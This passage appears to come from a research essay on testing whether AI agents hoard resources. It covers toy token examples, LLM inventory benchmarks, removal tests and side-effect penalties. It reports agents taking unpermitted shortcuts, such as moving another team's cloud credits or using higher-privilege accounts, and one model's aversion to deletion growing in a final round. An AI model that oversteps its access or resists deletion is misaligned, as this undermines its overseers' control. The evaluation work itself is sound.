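Deb and Krishnan built a fairer reference. Their simulated importer faces six hidden conditions, among them port congestion and shifts in demand, which the agent can infer only from noisy weekly readings. The reference policy receives the same readings, keeps an exact probability for each condition, simulates about 200 possible futures for each candidate order, and takes the cheapest. It has one advantage, because it uses the true probabilities of change, which the language models get only as a verbal description. Deb and Krishnan then place an agent's total cost on a scale between a base-stock policy that ignores the readings and this reference:

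skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_ref)

In one episode, the base-stock policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26. The reference policy could also provide a prudent order for each week, and subtracting that order from Claude's would measure excess directly.

### When tokens are free

If tokens are free, holding three, four or five of them gives the same return of 1, so return no longer determines a single reserve. This case arises often because many digital resources, especially permissions, are free to the agent that takes them. If an evaluator treated the largest of the tied holdings as the reserve, the hoarder would have no excess, and neither would an agent that requested every permission an administrator was willing to grant.

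The better convention is to take the smallest optimal reserve. Three tokens is the reserve at every positive cost below 0.10, so it is also the limit as the cost falls to zero. Holdings that cost the agent nothing can also harm others, as spare administrator rights do when an attacker takes over the account.

Under this convention, an agent can show an excess without any tendency to hoard. If it is indifferent between three, four and five tokens and chooses among them at random, it will average an excess of one. Training on return won't correct this, because the return is the same in all three cases. The evaluator can distinguish indifference from hoarding by adding a small penalty for each token and running the test again. An indifferent agent that responds to the penalty should settle at three, while a hoarder will stay at five. The penalty has to be large enough for the agent to have learned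 to respond to it. At 0.01 a token, two surplus tokens lower the return by only 0.02, which an imperfectly trained agent could easily ignore.

### Posting the fee

Three agents in the gate example hold two tokens above the reserve, and one of them does so only because it has the odds wrong. We can identify that agent by announcing at the start that the fee will be 1. The reserve then falls to one token, which is certain to be enough. The prudent agent drops from three tokens to one, and the misinformed agent drops from five to one. The shopper stays at five, because it can now be sure of having four tokens left for the good it wants. The hoarder also stays at five.

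The test works because the notice gives every agent the same correct belief about the fee. Any holdings that came from a wrong belief should disappear, and whatever remains must have another source. The misinformed agent's two surplus tokens were a sensible reserve given what it believed about the fee. Retraining it to want fewer tokens would change its preferences when the error was in its belief, and it might then run short when fees really were high.

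Posting a higher fee separates the two agents that stayed at five. If the notice gives a fee of 3, a shopper with five tokens would have only two left after paying, too few for a good priced 4, so it takes only three. The hoarder still takes five. The higher fee also makes the minimal agent fail if its policy is simply to take one token.

This test is informative only if the agent reads the notice and believes it. An agent that never learned to use notices will behave as before, and its surplus will look like hoarding. If an agent takes one token when the posted fee is 1 and three when it is 3, it has evidently read both notices. A hoarder's behaviour provides no such evidence, so the evaluator needs a separate check, such as asking the agent, if it is a language model, what the fee was.

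### Changing the cost, the risk of loss and the time left

The evaluator can do the same for other features of the environment by changing each one, recomputing the reserve and checking whether the agent's holdings change with the reserve.

A prudent agent that faces the usual uncertain fee takes three tokens when each costs less than 0.10, two between 0.10 and 0.20, one between 0.20 and 0.70, and none above that. The misinformed agent takes five up to a cost of 0.20 and then none, so at 0.15 it looks as unresponsive to cost as the hoarder. The test therefore works best if the fee is posted first. With the fee posted as 1, the shopper's four extra tokens bring it 0.5 in total, so it gives them up once they cost more than 0.125 each. The cost at which an agent gives up its surplus measures how much the surplus is worth to it. The hoarder never gives up its surplus, and at 0.25 a token its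 return is −0.25, while a prudent agent earns 0.45.

**Risk of loss.** Suppose each token has a one-in-four chance of vanishing before the agent reaches the gate. Three tokens give a return of 0.75, four give 0.76 and five give 0.74, so the reserve rises to four. At a loss rate of one half, it rises to five, which is also the number the hoarder holds, so that setting can't be used to tell the two apart. Beyond a loss rate of about 93%, the reserve drops to zero because collecting even one token lowers the return. A prudent agent's holdings should therefore rise with the risk and then fall to zero. Spoilage usually has the opposite effect. If leftover stock expires, each surplus unit reduces the return by more, so the reserve falls.

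**Time remaining.** Suppose the agent must pass two gates in a row, with independent fees, a reward of 1 at each and no chance to collect in between. The returns for three, four and five tokens are 1.62, 1.75 and 1.74, so the reserve is four. With one gate left the reserve is three, and after the last gate it is zero. A prudent agent should gather less as its task nears the end, and an agent that still gathers once the task is over has no task-related reason to. Deb and Krishnan's simulation lasts 26 weeks, and sea freight takes at least three. A prudent manager wouldn't order by sea in the last three weeks, because the goods would arrive too late to sell.

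### Language models that manage stock

Simulated businesses provide most of the evidence on how language models set reserves, although researchers built them to test management skill. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 20 vending machines at five kinds of site, a shared warehouse, a catalogue of 1,372 products and 40,000 yuan in cash. The model had 180 simulated days to maximise its net assets. Orders took three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. For comparison, a program set stock targets using the newsvendor ratio and the last 30 days of sales, and restocked weekly.

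The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with 309,000 on average, and the other four models finished with less: GLM-5.3-Flash with 148,000, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 134,000, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 103,000 and Kimi K3 with 92,000. Each model ran three times in a single simulated world, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Some of the shortfall came from buying too much. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. It ordered 80 more units of one product when 2,158 unexpired units were already in the warehouse and none had sold during that period. A count of holdings would show a large excess, but Kimi K3 also left machines empty while the products they needed sat in the warehouse. Repeating an old order without checking the warehouse looks more like poor bookkeeping than a wish to own things. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted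 only 0.16% of its stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of site-days. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wasted 1.85% and had empty machines on under 2% of site-days.

The scoring also weakens the evidence because unsold stock counts towards the final score, as it does in *Vending-Bench* and the vending task in *EcoGym* (2026). A surplus unit therefore costs only 0.03 yuan a day in rent until it expires, much like a nearly free token at the gate.

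Over-ordering could come from biased judgement, incompetence or acquisitiveness, and each should produce different errors. An acquisitive agent should order too much wherever it can. An agent biased towards the average should order too much when the best order is small and too little when it is large. An incompetent agent should err in both directions, and do better when it has a calculator or a good rule.

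Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested the bias towards the average. Three language models played the newsvendor for 15 rounds at a time, with a selling price of 12 and demand equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. The best order is 225 when a unit costs 3, and 75 when it costs 9. The table shows the models' average orders alongside results from an earlier experiment on people.

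| | Best order 225 | Best order 75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

All three models ordered too little when units were cheap, which an agent that liked holding stock would be unlikely to do. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to anchoring on the average demand, as people do, but that explains only part of it. When units were expensive, anchoring should have put the order between 75 and the average of 150, as it did for people, but all three models ordered more than 150. Their orders barely changed when the unit cost tripled, so a general failure to respond to cost fits the figures at least as well. The errors persisted when the prompt included the formula for the best order, so ignorance of the rule does not fully explain them.

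Zhao and colleagues measured anchoring with a factor α, defined by

order = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

where μ is average demand and q* the best order. An α of 0 is optimal and an α of 1 means ordering the average. With cheap units, GPT-4o scored about 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which means that it ordered less than the average when it should have ordered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring at all. A prompt that encouraged slower reflection cut the factor for Qwen-2.5-72B from 0.7 to 0.255. An appetite for stock would not obviously respond to such a prompt, whereas careless reasoning would.

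Qwen-2.5-72B overstocked when orders carried over from one period to the next. It held 6.76 times the average demand for one period and ran out 26% of the time. GPT-4.1 held only 2.38 times the average demand and ran out 25% of the time, so Qwen's extra stock gave it no added protection compared with a better-timed policy. In the same task, DeepSeek-V3 held too little stock and had shortages in 54% of periods.

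In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a cost test. They set the critical fractile at 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95 across 1,320 inventory problems and recorded how often each method ended a period with leftover stock. A capped base-stock rule, which limits the size of each order, had leftovers in 47% of periods at the lowest fractile and 60% at the highest. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 74% and 76%. The model had leftovers about as often whether or not shortages were expensive, as the hoarder would.

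Some of that stock was still prudent. In a third of the problems, one order in four never arrived, and the base-stock rule didn't account for this. In those problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.353 and the rule scored 0.154, on a scale where 1 means meeting all demand with no leftovers. When demand was stable and deliveries were reliable, the rule scored higher, at 0.802 against 0.653. Baek and colleagues report the leftovers for all the problems together, so their figures don't show how much of the model's surplus guarded against lost orders and how much was excess.

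*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) ran a test similar to the posted-fee test. It gave GPT-4o the exact parameters of its inventory problem instead of noisy answers from a simulated user and found no significant improvement (p = 0.66), so wrong beliefs about the problem were evidently not what held GPT-4o back. Deb and Krishnan found the same gap between knowing and acting in newer models. All four models they tested identified 84% to 88% of the hidden disruptions, usually within a week, but their average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake during a port blockage. It ordered nothing while its shelves were empty because it counted the 104 units stuck behind the blockage as stock on the way.

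The posted-fee test therefore removes wrong beliefs, but what remains may be bad control as well as excess, a limit that is not visible in the gate example. Language models can also be better at describing a prudent policy than at following one. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a model-written ordering rule that buys more when future stock is more uncertain, as a prudent reserve requires, and slightly outperformed a strong standard policy.

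Other evidence points away from hoarding. *LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2025) had five OpenAI models run a lemonade stand for 30 days. Stock left at the end cost them between $0 and $103, while turning away customers for lack of stock cost between $363 and $9,004. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because a lost sale forfeits a whole profit margin and a leftover ingredient only its purchase price. Still, two of the models ran out of stock on 29 or 30 of the 30 days. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, but more reasoning may not have fixed the biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on tests of cognitive bias, and no family showed less bias with reasoning.

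In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), small reasoning models chose among bids in auctions where the winner pays what it bid. Their wrong answers leaned towards the largest bid, and they sometimes did not choose the option their own reasoning had ranked best. This result fits an appetite better than a pull towards the average. A larger bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. The models may have valued winning, or they may have followed a shallow rule that associates the biggest number with success.

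On balance, bias and poor control explain most of the over-ordering in these studies, because the same models often order too little as well. The flat overstocking of Gemini 3 Flash is the result most worth following up. A follow-up could rerun Baek and colleagues' problems with demand announced in advance and deliveries guaranteed, so that a prudent agent would have almost no stock left over. If the model still had leftovers in three periods out of four, even with a calculator to work out its orders, acquisitiveness would become a serious explanation.

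## Testing what the holdings are worth by taking them away

An evaluator who cannot calculate the prudent reserve can still learn what an agent's holdings do for its task, by removing some of them and checking whether the agent does worse. The counterfactual value of holdings is the change in expected return when the holdings change and everything else stays the same. For an agent in state s that holds h units, the value of the last k units is

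C(s, h, k) = E[G | s, h] − E[G | s, h − k]

where G is the return under the task's reward from that state onwards.

Observation alone is a poor substitute for editing an agent's holdings. In a simulated marketplace run by language models, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message. These agents may have misstated facts to obtain stock, or been overloaded and skipped their checks. The study could not separate these explanations, and the association almost vanished under stricter labelling of messages. Low stock may also indicate a business already in trouble. Cutting the stock of a random half of the agents would at least rule out that last explanation.

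The evaluator saves the environment and the agent's memory at a chosen moment. From that saved copy, the evaluator sets the holdings to 0, 1, 2 and so on, lets the agent play on many times at each setting, and plots the average return against the quantity held. Another set of runs should reload the saved state and write back the original number, to show whether editing itself disturbs the agent.

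At the gate, the result depends on whether the agent can still collect tokens after the edit.

| Tokens held | Chance of passing once collecting is over | Added by the last token | Best return if the agent can still collect | Added by the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.85 | – |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
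| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tokens four and five are worth nothing to the task at either moment. The first three are worth only 0.05 each while the agent can replace them, because it loses only that much by replacing one. An evaluator who wants to know what the holdings do should therefore edit them after the agent can no longer replace them.

Removing resources one at a time can give misleading values when they can replace or depend on each other. If an agent has two payment cards, it loses nothing when the evaluator takes either one and everything when the evaluator takes both. If it has a password and the address of the server it opens, losing either one is as bad as losing both, so adding the two losses gives twice the true total. The evaluator should also remove resources in groups, although ten kinds of resource make 1,024 possible combinations.

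Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured how the value of a budget varies with its size for a language model that repairs faulty programs. They capped the text the model could process at roughly the amount needed for one, two or four attempts. On 18 tasks, it succeeded in 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% of runs, respectively. The second attempt added 7.8 points, and the next two added about 5.8 each. With 54 to 72 runs at each level, the standard error on the first increase is about 8.5 points, so the data show that more budget helps but not that its value diminishes. A smaller model solved 11.1% of the tasks with no cap but none under any of the caps, so budgets in this range were worth nothing to it.

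### Best policy, own policy and price

The value of the same holdings can differ depending on whether a solver or the trained agent plays on after k units are removed. Using a solver gives their value under the best policy, V∗(s, h) − V∗(s, h − k), which describes the incentive to hold. Using the trained agent gives their value under its own policy, which may be much lower if it uses its resources badly.

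Agents often use extra budget poorly. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a search agent with a budget of 100 tool calls answered 12.6% of questions correctly, while an agent limited to 10 calls but given a tracker of its remaining budget answered 12.8%. Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit from a running countdown in program repair, so the tracker's effect may depend on the task. *ResearchGym* (2026) resumed its agent's best run on each research task with 12 more hours and $10 more to spend, but the results did not improve because the agent spent most of the extra time on retries. In *R³-Bench* (2026), models that divided one budget among several problems did worse than an allocation based on each problem's measured response to extra budget. Under a tight budget, most models missed problems mainly because they spent too much on others. In all these cases,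 a rerun with the agent's own policy would put a low value on extra budget, even where a better policy could use it.

A third way to value holdings uses the agent's own critic. Many training methods include a critic, which is a network that learns to predict the return from each state. An evaluator can edit the holdings in the critic's input and read the new prediction without running any new episodes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. They took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only the inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, the fuller late inventory lowered the predicted return in both scenes.

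Tools do not make the game harder, so it is strange that the critic values them this way. Naderi and colleagues explain that the agent has no memory and that its critic uses the inventory as a record of how many achievements are already complete. They did not rerun the episodes from the edited states. A rerun from an early scene with late-game tools would probably show that the tools help, because the first-time rewards would still be available. The critic's predictions made more sense when a tool was immediately useful. In 95.61% of 3,483 states where the agent faced a diamond and carried an iron pickaxe, the critic predicted a higher return with both present than with either or both removed.

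If the critic were accurate for the edited states, its estimates would match the results of reruns under the agent's own policy. If they differ, the edit has probably put the agent in a situation its training did not cover.

Most deployed language-model agents have no critic that provides value estimates, but an evaluator can find out what they would give up to keep something. The table compares three valuations of the fourth and fifth tokens together. For the second, the evaluator removes the tokens while the agent can still collect more. For the third, the evaluator asks each agent the most it would give up for two more tokens when it is at the gate with three.

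| Agent | Task value, best policy | Task value, own policy | Highest price it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Shopper | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Hoarder | 0 | 0.10 | Above every price tested |

The value of 0.10 under the agent's own policy is the cost of buying the tokens again. Three agents replace what the evaluator removed, but the prudent agent doesn't. The last column shows that they do so for different reasons. The misinformed agent would pay for a better chance of passing, and the shopper would pay for its chance of buying the good.

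Real prices are harder to interpret. In the trading game of *SidConArena* (2026), language models sometimes gave several units of other resources for a single Ship, which the rules valued at about one unit. Ships also serve as currency in a later auction, so foresight may explain some of the premium. Removing one Ship and comparing the final scores would show how much. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred prices from models' choices and found that removing the positive wording from the description of one feature, access to a club, halved its estimated value. A price that depends so much on wording is weak evidence of a stable desire.

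*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared models' buying and selling prices for the same consumer goods. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern known as the endowment effect. All the models tested asked less to sell a good than they would pay to buy it. This is weak evidence against the idea that language models tend to hold on to what they have, since the goods were hypothetical items in a questionnaire.

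### Option value and keeping choices open

Someone might defend the hoarder by saying that its spare tokens keep its options open. Economists have a precise version of this idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as clearing a forest, when waiting would bring better information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as

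option value = E[max{·}] − max{E[·]}

The first term is the expected return from choosing after the uncertainty clears up, and the second is the return from the best choice made in advance.

In the example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a forest left standing for now and preserved later is worth 320 if its species prove valuable and 60 if they don't. Clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a planner who must decide today expects 190 from preserving the forest for good and 140 from committing to clear it later. A planner who waits will preserve it in the first case and clear it in the second, for an expected 230. The option value is 230 − 190 = 40. It can't be negative, since a planner who waits can still make the same choice, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. The option value would be zero if waiting brought no information.

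Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or after it learns the price of the product may do better to wait, even if building now is profitable. Fisher argues that this option value is formally equivalent to the environmental one, whereas the OECD cites later work that treats them as related but distinct.

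In the gate example, option value often counts against gathering early. An agent that could buy its tokens after seeing the fee would always buy exactly enough, and its expected return would be 1 − 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.93. An agent that must collect in advance gets at most 0.85, so postponing the purchase is worth 0.08. Tokens are not refundable, so buying them early is irreversible, like clearing the forest. Similarly, option value gives an agent a reason to request a permission at the start, rather than when it needs it, only if approval is slow or uncertain.

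Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later. If a set is always at least as good as any of its subsets, the person has a preference for flexibility. Kreps showed that such choices can be explained as if the person were uncertain about their future tastes. In the notation of Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, the value of a set A is

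V(A) = Σₛ π(s) · max uₛ(x), over x in A

where s is a possible future taste, π(s) is the weight on it, and uₛ(x) is how much someone with that taste likes item x. An agent that leaves the gate with four tokens can choose among the shops priced 1 to 4, and one with two tokens can choose between the shops priced 1 and 2. The larger set is worth more if the agent might come to want a good priced 3 or 4.

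This result lets an evaluator excuse almost any stockpile as "keeping options open" by imagining enough future tastes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) reduced that freedom. It studied choices over a richer collection of sets and showed that the possible future tastes behind a person's choices are essentially unique. In principle, enough such choices would reveal which uses an agent has in mind for its tokens.

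Option value justifies a reserve only when uncertain events could make the reserve useful for the agent's one objective. In the gate task, the fourth and fifth tokens have no such value because no fee exceeds three. POWER gives them a positive value because it averages over many goals, some of which involve the shops. That average describes how useful the tokens would be to agents in general, so it cannot show that this agent's task needed them.

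### Closing the shops

An evaluator can test whether an agent is holding tokens for another goal by removing their other uses. Suppose the evaluator closes the market, tells every agent, and leaves the fee unknown but posts its true odds. The reserve remains three tokens. The prudent agent still takes three, the shopper drops from five to three, and the hoarder stays at five. The misinformed agent also takes three, but only because the posted odds correct its beliefs about the fee. Without them, it would still take five and look like a hoarder. Unlike posting a fee of 3, closing the market separates the shopper from the hoarder whatever the price of the good the shopper wants.

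Psychologists use a similar test on animals. As *Predictive representations* (2024) describes it, experimenters train a rat to perform an action for food, let it eat until it is full, and then check whether it still performs the action when no food follows. A goal-directed animal stops because it no longer wants the outcome, while a habitual one carries on. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two versions for language-model agents. The experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. At the gate, the evaluator could let the agent visit the empty market a few times or put up a notice. An agent that ignores the notice but adapts after the visits has a problem with reading or trusting instructions rather than a habit.

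An agent that stays at five tokens when the shops are closed may be acting from habit, or it may value the tokens for their own sake. Raising the price of tokens, as in the earlier cost test, distinguishes these two explanations. The agent might also have a use for the tokens that the evaluator didn't know about and so didn't close off.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the nearest published equivalent in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten language models seven kinds of computer work, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving another team's cloud credits or submitting a job from an account with higher privileges. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it helped complete the task in only one. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. The published rates imply about 17 uses in 210 runs when it was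 useful and 1 in 210 when it wasn't. Almost all the behaviour disappeared when the shortcut had no use, as it does for the shopper. The evidence for any one model is weak because each ran only three times per version of a task, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts in the benchmark. Several of the shortcuts also had nothing to do with resources.

An evaluator can also remove the future uses of a holding by testing an agent in the final round of a game. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) compared how language models responded to threats in earlier rounds and in the final round, when no later play remained. If a model avoided deletion only because it would lose future points, its aversion should have faded in the final round, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's became slightly stronger. Safety training may have taught some models to react to threats of deletion whatever the stakes, which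 would look the same in this test as a desire to survive.

### Tracing the path from holdings to goals

Closing the market cuts a causal path between the tokens and the shopper's goal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a formal way to find such paths before running any experiment. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable affects another, and mark the agent's decision D and its utility U. An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy π∗,

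E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. Here X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose d, while the rest of the agent's conduct still follows π∗. The definition separates the effect of the decision through X from its effects by other routes.

In the gate example, let D be the number of tokens the agent decides to collect and X the number it holds on arrival. The optimal D is three, which gives a return of 0.85. If we still subtract 0.15 for collecting three tokens but set X to what it would have been had the agent collected one, the return falls to 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Because the return changes, the agent has an incentive to control its holdings. Setting X to what it would have been had the agent collected five leaves the return at 0.85. Computing the change in return for each quantity gives the same values as removing tokens after collecting ends.

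Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The task's diagram has a path from collecting through holdings to passing the gate. Unlike the shopper's diagram, it has no path through the shops to the reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Because the posts can change a user's opinions and those opinions affect clicks, the system has an incentive to manipulate them. Rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences would remove the path through opinions.

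An evaluator can use the path criterion to decide which uses to close, but not to determine whether a fifth token is worth less than a first, because both lie on the same path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not compare the strength of incentives. The evaluator must also know the causal relationships, and the diagrams contain only one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The definition refers only to optimal policies, so it gives the same result for the prudent agent and the hoarder, and the evaluator still has to rerun the trained agent.

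### Unfamiliar states, missing resets and noise

An agent may behave oddly after an edit because it has never been in the resulting state. If the hoarder always reached the gate with five tokens in training, it may not have learned to pay a fee when it holds two. Its failure would make the missing three tokens look more valuable than they are. The evaluator can limit edits to quantities that appear in the agent's ordinary logs, or remove holdings through an event the agent has encountered before, such as a theft.

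Language-model agents raise a further problem because they read their own history. If an agent's history shows that it collected five tokens but it now has only three, it might go looking for the other two. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a study of agents sharing a limited service, faced a similar problem because the experimenters chose some of the agents' actions. They ran those actions through the same simulator step as the agents' free choices, so each agent's history listed them as its own requests with their real outcomes.

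The wording of an edit can also affect performance. Nabi and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to the instructions raised success from 53.5% to 60.7% under the same budget cap. Announcing the budget seemed to raise it to 57.9%, but that is 2.8 points lower than with the irrelevant sentence, a difference within the noise. An evaluator who tells an agent that its holdings have changed should compare it with an agent that received an equally long message about something else.

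Some environments cannot be reset, such as a live email account that other people use. The evaluator can instead start fresh episodes with randomly assigned holdings. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, lets an experimenter vary the total budget while keeping the rest fixed. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) started its agents with 10, 15 or 30 units of power. This method measures the value of starting holdings, and an agent that starts with less may make up the difference by gathering more. In the gate example, it would give the first token a value of 0.05, although the token is worth 0.7 at the last moment.

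Even with a perfect simulator, the evaluator needs many runs. To detect a fall in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, each arm of the comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per arm. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.85, it gives about 680. *Survival at Any Cost?* used 10 runs for each combination of model and scenario. With 10 runs per arm, an evaluator would detect the larger fall only about one time in ten.

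The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Nabi and colleagues ran each of 136 tasks four times in every condition of their main experiment, for 544 runs per condition, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. Their 95% interval for the effect of announcing the budget extended about 3.5 points either side of the estimate.

Using the same random events in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources* used the same random seed across conditions, so each simulated group faced the same lotteries under every instruction. If removing holdings can only turn successes into failures, and does so in one of every ten pairs of runs, about 80 matched pairs would be enough to detect the fall in success rate from 0.9 to 0.8. A language model's outputs still vary between the two runs of a pair,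 so the reduction is usually smaller in practice.

Showing that surplus holdings are worthless takes more care than showing that they are useful, because a noisy experiment will also find no difference. If both arms succeed 90% of the time over 200 runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.06. That is enough to show that two tokens add less than their combined cost of 0.10. If the tokens were free, a gain of 0.02 would justify taking them, and narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 1,700 runs per arm.

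## Reachable states and attainable utility

The fourth and fifth tokens don't help with the gate task, but an agent that carries them through the gate can buy goods that the prudent agent can't afford. Two measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, quantify such differences in what an agent could do later, whatever its task. Researchers designed both to discourage side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. An evaluator can use the same formulas to score accumulation, but the result depends heavily on the comparison state and on whether the score counts gains or losses.

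### Relative reachability

A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly will seldom think to penalise it for breaking the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore add a general penalty to the reward at every step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here d is the deviation of the agent's current state s from a baseline state s′, and β is a weight. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the little time saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs does not outweigh the reward for making an omelette.

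To define the deviation, they first define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. At γᵣ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to y. Below 1, nearby states count for more than distant ones. With γᵣ = 0.9, for example, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 and a state seven steps away has 0.48. Relative reachability is then

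d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. It is the average, over all states y, of the reachability that the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Averaging over all states makes the measure sensitive to the size of the damage. A simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), records only how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

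Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The first is the agent's starting state. The inaction baseline is the state that would have arisen by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have arisen if the agent had done nothing on its last step only.

They tested these baselines in gridworlds, which are simple games on a board of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it is destroyed. In a third, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and they tuned β separately for every penalty and game. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

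| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away from the customer | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, collects the reward, puts the vase back | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |

Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach. The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for that loss, although the agent did not cause it. The inaction baseline avoids this problem, but it penalizes the agent for saving the vase, which would have broken without the agent, and the penalty continues until the agent lets the vase break. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. The simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), failed the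 box game with all three baselines.

Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The correction is to compare two futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. It is still hard to define doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes. Because the baseline is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

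### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility is the optimal value, from the current state, of a reward function other than the agent's own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used it to generalise relative reachability. Spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many goals, they point out, including whatever goal the designers should have specified but didn't. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In its simplest form, the reward with their penalty is

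R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over n auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the action value, the return under the i-th auxiliary reward if the agent takes action a and then follows the best policy for that reward. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The 2019 version divides the sum by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing, instead of by n, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. With that scaling, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes a task whose completion ends the episode. Finishing cuts every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty is λ, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing.

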